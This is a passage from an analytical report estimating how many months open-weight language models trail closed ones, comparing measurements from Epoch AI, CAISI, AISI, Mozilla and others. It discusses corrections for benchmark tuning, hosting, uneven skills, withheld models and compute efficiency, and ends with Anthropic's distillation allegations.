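The 5 per cent rule accounts for most of the difference. The frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, so four months correspond to just under 5 points. The remaining 3 points or so are how far an open model can fall short of a former leader and still count as level with it. The conversion uses the whole gap, without that allowance. A converted figure is therefore best compared with Epoch's six months, and the difference between 6.5 and 4 is not evidence that the lag has changed.

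The result also depends on the period used to calculate the growth rate. Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The frontier therefore rose more slowly in that period than the longer trend. The interval for the gap adds further uncertainty, because at 14.5 points a year, 7 to 11 points is a lag of 5.8 to 9.1 months.

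The method doesn't work on an index whose tests change. On 27 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Converting that 18-point gap into months would require knowing how fast the frontier rises on that version of the index, which was only weeks old.

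Time horizons need a different formula because they grow by doubling:

lag ≈ doubling time of closed models × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)

Mozilla applied this approach to METR's data in September 2026. In its fit, the closed models' horizon was 1.74 times the open models' horizon and doubled every 5.5 months. The base-2 logarithm of 1.74 is 0.8, so the lag is 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months. If the closed models' horizon doubled every four months instead, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months.

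The two scales give similar estimates of the gap. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Mozilla's gap of 0.8 doublings would then be about 4 ECI points, and Mozilla reports an ECI gap of 5 points on 1 September. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scales were independent, because Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons among the results it uses to calculate the ECI.

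### Comparing the published measurements

Epoch AI's earlier measurement, from October 2025, covers 2023 onward. It averages the lag over capability levels instead of days. For each level that both open and closed models had reached, it takes the time between the closed and open models reaching it. This leaves out the waiting time between open releases, which the daily average of May 2026 includes. Here too, score differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, tied with GPT-4, which scored 126.

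Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from what its report calls a simplified reproduction of METR's analysis. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, Mozilla's estimate is slightly longer than Epoch's four months.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because they argue that a benchmark only separates the models of its own time. They tested early models on school mathematics and short programming problems, reasoning models on competition mathematics and very hard exam questions, and agents on long tasks in software, research and customer service. They ran most of the tests themselves, then measured how long open models took to match a leading closed model from the start of each era. Open models matched Claude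 Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 after six months.

| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average over levels since 2023, ties count as matches | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average over days from January to May, 5 per cent rule | 4 months, or 6 if strictly higher |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.1, looking back from each record open release | 3.4 months for the latest (range 2.2 to 9.8) |
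| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Separate tests for each era, waiting for an open model to equal a chosen closed one | 8.5 months for reasoning, 4.8 and 6 for agents |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Fit to METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index, looking back from the day of the weights | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The figures in the last column measure different things. yaroslavvb's figures and Raschka's 64 days apply to the day an open model came out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's four months also include the weeks in which the best open model was getting older. Cloutier and colleagues' figures are the longest because they measure the time until an open model equals a particular closed one.

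### A worked example with Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on Friday 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* report. The weights came out on 4 November. On the Progress Index K3.1 Pro scores 337, and Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level. There are three possible figures for the lag:

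- From 1 September to the service launch on 23 October is 52 days.
- From 1 September to the release of the weights on 4 November is 64 days.
- From 1 September to 3 December, the day Raschka published the comparison, is 93 days.

The first two figures measure how long Moonshot took to reach a level that Anthropic had already reached. The third measures how old that level was on 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) confuses the third figure with the first two by reporting that Kimi reached the level within 93 days. Moonshot took 52 days, or 64 if counted to the release of the weights, and the other 29 days passed after that release.

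The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops all at once. A new closed model doesn't change it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after the release of Kimi's weights. Fable 5.2 scores 368, so the gap was 31 points on 3 December, but the lag was still counted from 1 September, when closed models first reached 337.

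K3.1 Pro caused such a drop. Its predecessor, K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. If no other open model passed K3 on this index in the meantime, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. The next day, K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days.

Plotted over time, the lag therefore looks like the teeth of a saw, and a measurement on a single day mostly reflects how recently an open developer released something. The average between two record open releases is

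average lag ≈ lag at release + half the time until the next record open model

For K3 that is 95 days plus half of 100, or about 145 days. The average lag over every day from 27 July to 3 December is 129 days, or 4.2 months, again assuming that no other open model came between K3 and K3.1 Pro. That is close to Epoch's average for the first five months of the year, although neither model was more than 95 days behind at release. But Raschka's index doesn't use a 5 per cent rule, so Epoch's strict figure of six months is the fairer comparison.

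A forecaster estimating how long an open model will take to match a new closed one should use the lags at release, plus an allowance for open models that fall short of the closed model. The average lag measures how far behind closed models the best open model is, in time, on a typical day.

### Whether the lag is narrowing

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is narrowing. They find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new era. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, roughly a year and a half after that model's release. The lag was then 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents.

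The pattern depends heavily on which models Cloutier and colleagues chose. Half of 8.5 months is about 4.3 months, which fits Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.2, which stayed ahead for six months. They chose Opus 4.5 as the start of the agentic era for its reliability, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. The long first era is also doubtful. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about May 2024, some 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch also rated Llama 3.1 405B as on par with the best closed model until September 2024, while Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. Even within the first era, Cloutier and colleagues treat DeepSeek-V3 as a match for GPT-4o, which came out only about seven months earlier.

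The series by yaroslavvb also shows a decline, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 for V4-Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. But the ECI puts DeepSeek-V3's lag at three and a half months, so much of the decline may come from how the index treats older models.

*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), a post for the AI company Doubleword, shows how much a trend can depend on the index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight-line projection reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that their average lag was almost constant, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it had grown moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show open models catching up even if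 they aren't in general. On 3 December, the lag on Raschka's index was 93 days.

Epoch's data show almost no change in the lag. It averaged 3.5 months in the October 2025 study and four months in 2026, which is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and part of the increase may come from averaging over days. Over the period studied in 2026, the best open and closed scores each rose by about 5 points, and the gap between them was 7.7 points on the first day and 7.8 on the last. Mozilla reports a smaller gap of 5 points for 1 September, but that is a snapshot taken five weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out, and Mozilla notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

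In Mozilla's fit, open models seem to be catching up, because their horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5. If both rates held, open models would draw level after about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. Small errors in either rate would change that date a lot. If the open models' horizon doubled every 5 months instead, they would take three and a half years to draw level.

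Tom's Hardware predicted in late November that the lag could widen, with Chinese developers falling up to nine months behind as processors and other companies' model outputs become harder to access. The measured lags don't yet show this. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at more than half a year, but a measurement of one field at one date doesn't establish a trend.

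The general lag has not clearly narrowed or widened since 2024. By Raschka's figures, the lag for the leading open model at the time rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind on 1 December, doesn't belong in this series because it was the best American open model but not the best overall.

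A wait for the next open model can easily be mistaken for a change of trend. If K3.1 Pro still leads the open models at the end of March 2027, the lag will be 211 days, or seven months, even if the next open model then cuts it back to two months. Better evidence that the lag is growing would be several leading open models in a row that are more than 130 days behind when their weights are released. To show that it is shrinking, several in a row would have to be less than 64 days behind, on an index that doesn't depend mainly on coding.

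## How to correct the measured lag for what public benchmarks miss

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, four months or six on a strict comparison, is accurate only if test scores reflect ability equally well for open and closed models. They may not, for five known reasons. Some make open models look better than they are and others worse, so correcting for only one can move the estimate further from the truth.

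### Tuning to public tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark. A model may learn the answers because its developer failed to filter them out of the training text, or the developer may keep adjusting the model until its score rises. Either way, the score rises by more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Both open and closed developers can do this, so it shortens the measured lag only if open developers do it more.

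Private benchmarks, whose questions evaluators don't publish, can be used to check the lag measured on public ones. The broadest comparison covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with about 110 measurements. It measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each score level, with levels usually set 5 percentage points apart. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, public benchmarks understate the lag by a factor of 1.8.

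That factor, the ratio of the two lags, is more reliable than either lag alone. A new open model often passes several levels at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. Kimi K2.5, for example, produced one measurement of about ten months, although the model as a whole was less far behind. This lengthens the measured lag on both kinds of benchmark, so the effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

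It also complicates the researchers' other finding, that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The levels that R1 failed to reach count toward the measured lag only once a later open model reaches them, and by then the lag is long. The lag grew on both sets of benchmarks, which is some evidence that the growth is real, but the method affects both sets in the same way.

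Tuning need not explain the whole factor of 1.8, because open models may also be worse at the kinds of work the private benchmarks cover. Those benchmarks include abstract puzzles, very hard mathematics and long software tasks, while the public ones include older exam questions that most leading models now answer correctly. The private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles reach closed developers' servers during testing. If this raised closed models' scores, the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

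The same researchers run one of the private benchmarks, WeirdML, which consists of unusual programming tasks in machine learning. Their 2025 paper, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but didn't match the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, and no open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview came out. On Raschka's index, by contrast, R1 matched o1-preview on the day R1 came out. WeirdML had only 19 tasks at the time, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

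Readers can check for tuning to benchmarks by comparing the developer's own results with an outsider's. They can also see whether the gap changes when an index adds new tests, which developers have had less time to prepare for. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis added in the autumn of 2026. But one of those benchmarks measures how often a model makes things up, so the wider gap may reflect a difference in that skill rather than tuning.

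### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, also finds a longer lag than the public indices do. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4-Pro look level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

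CAISI scored models on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. Its statistical model resembles the one behind the ECI but is simpler:

probability of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

The scoring method uses a separate difficulty for each question but no separate slope for each benchmark. A model that leads by 400 points on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI judged V4-Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days earlier.

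GPT-5.5 led V4-Pro by more on a private test of programming than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4-Pro solved 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times V4-Pro's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one.

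OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 per cent on the public SWE-bench and 41 per cent on the private PortBench, almost the same as V4-Pro, so V4-Pro's gap may not be due to tuning. Unless OpenAI also tuned its model to SWE-bench, PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. A gap between public and private scores is therefore good evidence of tuning only if closed models of similar overall ability don't show it.

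Critics have objected to CAISI's motives. CAISI says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

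CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers part of this objection. But its weights still matter, because each of the five fields counts equally even though abstract reasoning and cybersecurity had only one benchmark each. If V4-Pro's score follows those weights, the three tests where it did worst compared with GPT-5.5 make up half of its score. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

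The agency's next result showed a lag of six months instead of eight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released 187 days earlier. Part of the difference may come from the change in tests, because the later results don't include the abstract puzzles. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

### Poor hosting of open models

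Private tests can make the lag look longer because open models, unlike closed ones, are often tested on servers their developers didn't set up. To keep the developer from collecting their questions, evaluators often rent an open model from another company that promises not to keep their data. That company's software may have faults, or it may store the parameters in fewer bits than the developer recommends, and either can lower the model's score.

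This affects private benchmarks most, so it could account for part of the factor of 1.8. The researchers behind that figure use outside hosts for WeirdML, and say that METR does too, as does Epoch AI for FrontierMath. The model table Epoch AI published with its May measurement includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 hosted by Fireworks, and a version of GLM-4.7 hosted by Together.

CAISI avoids bad hosting by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. Before relying on its results for V4-Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. V4-Pro still came out eight months behind, so bad hosting can't explain most of the longer lag. The check could still miss server faults that show up only in long tasks, because it tested only short exam answers.

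Settings can affect scores as much as the choice of server. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A loss of that size matters more near the top of the scale. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on one of those tests, and a drop of 5 percentage points would cut its odds of success by a factor of 3.4. That equals about 215 points on CAISI's scale, more than the difference between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6, although mathematics is only one of the fields in the overall score.

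Scores also vary between runs, even when the evaluators are careful. On ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points. It scored 24 per cent in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month.

The frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year on the ECI, so every point that an open model loses to a bad host adds about 25 days to its measured lag. No one has measured the average loss. It seems reasonable to subtract up to a month from the lag if the evaluator doesn't check its hosts, and almost nothing if it first reproduces the developer's public scores. Readers can look for evidence of that check, and for scores of the same model on two different hosts.

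### Uneven skills

Open models can match closed ones in one skill and trail far behind in another. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro to GPT-5's 89.8, and it was slightly ahead on one set of mathematics problems. But on Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, it scored 40 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5. All of these tests were public, so tuning to public benchmarks doesn't by itself explain why the gap varies so much.

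Cybersecurity is the skill with the most separate measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July 2026, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure comes from long simulated attacks. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because there are fewer of them and because a model with the necessary security skills may still stall in one if it loses track of a long plan.

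The firm Lyptus Research measured time horizons on security tasks. Open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon on these tasks has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

A skill unrelated to security shows a similar lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a benchmark that tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of three partly assembled pieces of IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The test is narrow because it covers only three pieces of furniture.

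| Skill | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if strictly higher |
| Security, time horizon | Lyptus Research, April 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Security, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| Security, long simulated attacks | AISI, July 2026 | just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Security, combined score | CAISI, July 2026 | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
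| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Security index | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The last row seems to conflict with Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which described GLM-5.3 in August as close to the US frontier. Dates may explain part of the difference. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the best open model as about equal to the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If they count back from October, GLM-5.3 was only 4 to 5 months behind when Z.ai announced it on 14 August, and the other two months passed after the announcement. The choice of tests may explain the rest, because Z.ai published its own scores on two benchmarks, while Epoch AI used an index.

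A strong general model can be weaker in one field, as Kimi K3 is in security. When its weights came out, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. UK AISI and CAISI found that it beat GLM-5.2 on security tasks but was significantly below the leading closed models. They didn't convert the gap into months, and K3's combined security score has a wide uncertainty interval because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

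A forecast about a particular skill should therefore start from a lag measured on that skill. If there is none, the forecast can use the general lag and extend the long end of its range by perhaps two or three months. A lag from one field can't be used for another, and AISI warns against generalizing from its security results to other capabilities. AISI also doesn't treat the shorter lag it found in July as a forecast, because the closed models of April 2026 had made unusually large jumps and it did not know whether open models would repeat them.

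### Closed models held back from the public

The best-known recent closed model withheld from the public is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company at first offered only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. Epoch AI's table also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

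How far a restricted model moves the frontier depends on the skill. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78. AISI dates both models to April 2026, so on this kind of software work the restricted Mythos Preview put the true frontier at most a few weeks ahead of the public one. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38. Leaving out Mythos Preview therefore understates the lag in exploit development.

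The lag should run from the day the closed developer had the model, not the day it went on sale. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for 218 days, and counting that time would lengthen the lag before open models matched it from 14 months to about 21. Outsiders usually don't know when the developer first had the model, so the best substitute is the date of the first report of a restricted release or an outside test.

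Open developers also delay releases, but for less time than closed developers do. Moonshot held back K3's weights for eleven days, and Z.ai planned to withhold GLM-5.3's for two weeks. A comparison of what the two groups can build should adjust only for the difference between their delays. That difference could range from a few weeks to about seven months, and the upper figure comes from a single model that OpenAI finished in 2022.

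By contrast, restrictions on closed models make the lag shorter than measured for ordinary users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws. CAISI also tested closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions have them on. Someone who can't register therefore gets less from a closed model than its test score implies.

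### Skills removed on purpose

An open developer may also choose to leave out a skill. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that, according to Moonshot, the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems on a security test called xdev-bench-hard and an unrestricted version solves 90.5 per cent, which means the released model fails twice as often.

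CAISI's scale allows a rough conversion into months. The odds of success fall from 9.5 to 4.3, a factor of 2.2, which is about 140 points. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4-Pro, which was level with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so the frontier rose by about 54 points a month. At that pace, the removal set K3.1 Pro back by two to three months on this skill. This assumes that security ability rises as fast as general ability and that one benchmark represents the whole skill.

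Outsiders can't confirm the higher figure, because Moonshot hasn't released the unrestricted model. They also can't tell from a low score alone that a developer removed a skill. K3 was also weak at security compared with the closed frontier, though Moonshot had announced no such removal for it. The clearest evidence of a removal is the developer's description of the training data, and a drop in one skill between two versions that otherwise improved would support it.

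A measured lag in the affected skill overstates how far behind the developer is. It may also overstate how long others must wait to get the skill, because K3.1 Pro's licence permits further training. Someone with suitable security data could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out, though no one has published a test of how much that would recover. A forecaster predicting when an open model will have a dangerous skill should subtract the two to three months from the measured lag, while someone comparing the models available today should use the measured figure.

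### A corrected range for the general lag

The correction starts from Epoch AI's figures of four and six months. The factor of 1.8 for tuning is too large to apply in full, because the ECI already includes some private tests, such as FrontierMath. If private tests made up half its weight, the lag on that mix would be about seven months by the 17-benchmark comparison, and the private lag of nine months is 1.3 times that. Multiplying Epoch AI's figures by 1.3 to 1.8 gives a lag of 5 to 11 months. Allowing up to a month for bad hosting lowers the bottom of the range to about four months.

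CAISI's results help to narrow this because the agency hosts the models itself and uses some private tests. V4-Pro was 260 days behind when it was released on 24 April, and GLM-5.2 was 187 days behind on 16 June. If no better open model came out between those dates or before K3's weights were released on 27 July, the daily lag from 24 April to 27 July averaged 252 days, or 8.3 months. This figure could easily be off by a month or two, because CAISI found only that the models were similar to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

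A reasonable corrected range for the average lag in the first seven months of 2026 is 6 to 9 months, though anything from 4 to 11 is possible. Six months is Epoch's strict result without further correction, and 9 months is the midpoint of the lag on private benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of 4 to 8 months for an earlier period, though it relies on other organisations' data.

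The range is wide largely because it is unclear whether tuning multiplies the lag or adds a fixed amount to it. Open models are about four months further behind on the private benchmarks than on the public ones, which is also 1.8 times as far, and one such comparison isn't enough to tell which correction is right. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index on 3 December. Multiplying that lag by 1.3 to 1.8 gives 4 to 5.5 months, while adding four months gives 7. No private comparison of K3.1 Pro with the closed models of September is available to settle the question.

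These ranges apply to general ability and to closed models that customers can use. Open models trail the closed developers' unreleased models by longer, because the developers hold those models back for a time. This delay added seven months to the lag for GPT-4 but almost nothing for Mythos Preview, at least in ordinary software work.

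## How to test explanations of the short lag

The general lag has stayed roughly level since 2024, but projecting it forward assumes that whatever keeps it short will continue. The cause isn't obvious, because open developers catch up with far less compute. Epoch AI lists 5.8e24 FLOP of training compute for Kimi K2.5 and a speculative 6.6e25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. Yet K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5's release.

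The lag may be short because open developers copy published methods, train on closed models' answers, or benefit from progress that makes training cheaper for everyone. They may also have more compute than they used to, and the tests may overstate how good their models are. A proposed cause must have a large enough effect to explain the short lag, and it supports a projection only if that effect will last.

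### A formula for the lag

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the yearly efficiency gain. A developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute then has to wait until the requirement has fallen elevenfold:

gain^(lag in years) = compute ratio, so lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

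With a gain of 3× a year, the lag is 2.40 ÷ 1.10 = 2.2 years, or 26 months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag at a compute ratio of 11 |
|---|---|
| 3× | 26 months |
| 6× | 16 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |
| 121× | 6 months |
| 1,331× | 4 months |

The first four gains are published estimates. The last two are the gains needed to produce Epoch AI's strict lag of six months and its main figure of four months. A gain of more than a thousandfold a year is not credible as a general rate, so either the formula leaves something out or one of the numbers in it is wrong.

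The ratio has to compare a closed model with the open model that later matched it. A common mistake is to compare the two developers' budgets on the same day, which makes the estimated lag too long because the open developer's budget grows while it catches up.

### Choosing the lag to compare

Part of the mismatch comes from the four months, which is an average over days and counts near-ties as matches. The formula instead gives the time until an open model equals one particular closed model. Four such cases have compute estimates on both sides:

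| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Compute ratio | Time to match | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 11.5 | 7.5 months | 51× |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 10 | 8.5 months | 26× |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11.4 | 5.7 months | 170× |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 6.8 | 8.5 months | 15× |

Cloutier and colleagues made the first two matches, and CAISI made the last. K2.5 is the outlier, and it is also the weakest match, because it scored slightly below GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to score higher than GPT-5 on the ECI. It came 256 days after GPT-5, almost exactly when CAISI found V4-Pro level with GPT-5.

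The mismatch is much smaller than it first looks. After correcting for scores that overstate open models' abilities, the average lag is 6 to 9 months. At a ratio of 11, that lag would require a gain of 25× to 121× a year. That is still fast, but the lower half of the range is close to estimates of how quickly followers gain.

### Where the formula is weak

The closed models' compute is uncertain. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, so the figures for o1 and GPT-5 are rougher. An error of a factor of 2.2 in the ratio changes the lag by about three and a half months at a gain of 16× a year.

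The formula also assumes that all developers are equally efficient on a given date, which is false. xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6e26 FLOP. About a week after its release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a similar score with a fourteenth of the compute. At 16× a year, the formula would have predicted that this reduction would take eleven months. Open developers differ as much. Five months after Llama 3.1 405B was released, DeepSeek-V3 beat it on the ECI with less than a tenth of the compute, and Meta's training recipe was less efficient. Some of the apparent rapid catching up is therefore an efficient developer overtaking a less efficient one, which can't be repeated every year.

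The gain from more efficient methods may also vary with the amount of compute used. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from methods that save more as training compute grows. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Such methods help developers with the most compute more than others, which makes the short lag harder to explain.

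### How fast followers gain

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ mainly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates a gain of about 3× from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The formula requires the gain in training efficiency, but this estimate is for inference.

To estimate the yearly gain in training, Ho and colleagues first used twelve models from three generations of Llama to work out how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. They attributed the rest of the rise among leading models to better methods and data, which gives a gain of about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on those twelve models. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

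These figures describe progress among the leading developers. Developers that follow them may progress faster, because they know the goal is reachable, can read what others have published, and can train on the leaders' outputs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures followers' progress directly. For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time.

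The median gain across levels was 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgment, gave about 60×. Gains at individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, because some lines are based on only two or three models. The author's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

A commenter objected that the result came from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections stand, and both mean the gain looks too large. Newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models do more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the author's forecast for the following year implied a gain of 20×, and the commenter's implied about 13×.

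A gain of 13× to 20× could by itself explain the slower cases in the table of matches. Whether it will last depends on where it comes from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the overall gain at about 10× a year and gives reasons to doubt that new algorithms can account for it. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would mean a millionfold improvement, though the two models' designs are not very different. Better training data, including text written by other models, probably accounts for much of what their designs do not explain. Developers can keep data secret more easily than a general method, so a gain that depends on data is less certain to reach followers.

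### Published methods

Once one developer shows that something works, others often rebuild it quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad design came close to matching it. The team's version scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and may have used about half the compute. Other developers also quickly built their own reasoning models after o1.

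Open developers also copy one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an account from inside the Chinese industry that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining gap with further training. That would explain why several Chinese developers stay near the frontier at once.

Copying saves a follower from repeating the leader's research, but it can't offset a tenfold compute gap on its own. The leader can read the same papers and study the open models. The follower still needs time to find out what works, and perhaps three months to train a new model. Followers also still need compute for their own research. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

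This cause should last as long as outsiders can see new methods and at least one strong open developer keeps publishing. If AI Proem's account is right, the publishing depends heavily on DeepSeek.

### What Anthropic alleged about distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic said the three companies had used Claude's answers to train their own models.

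| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

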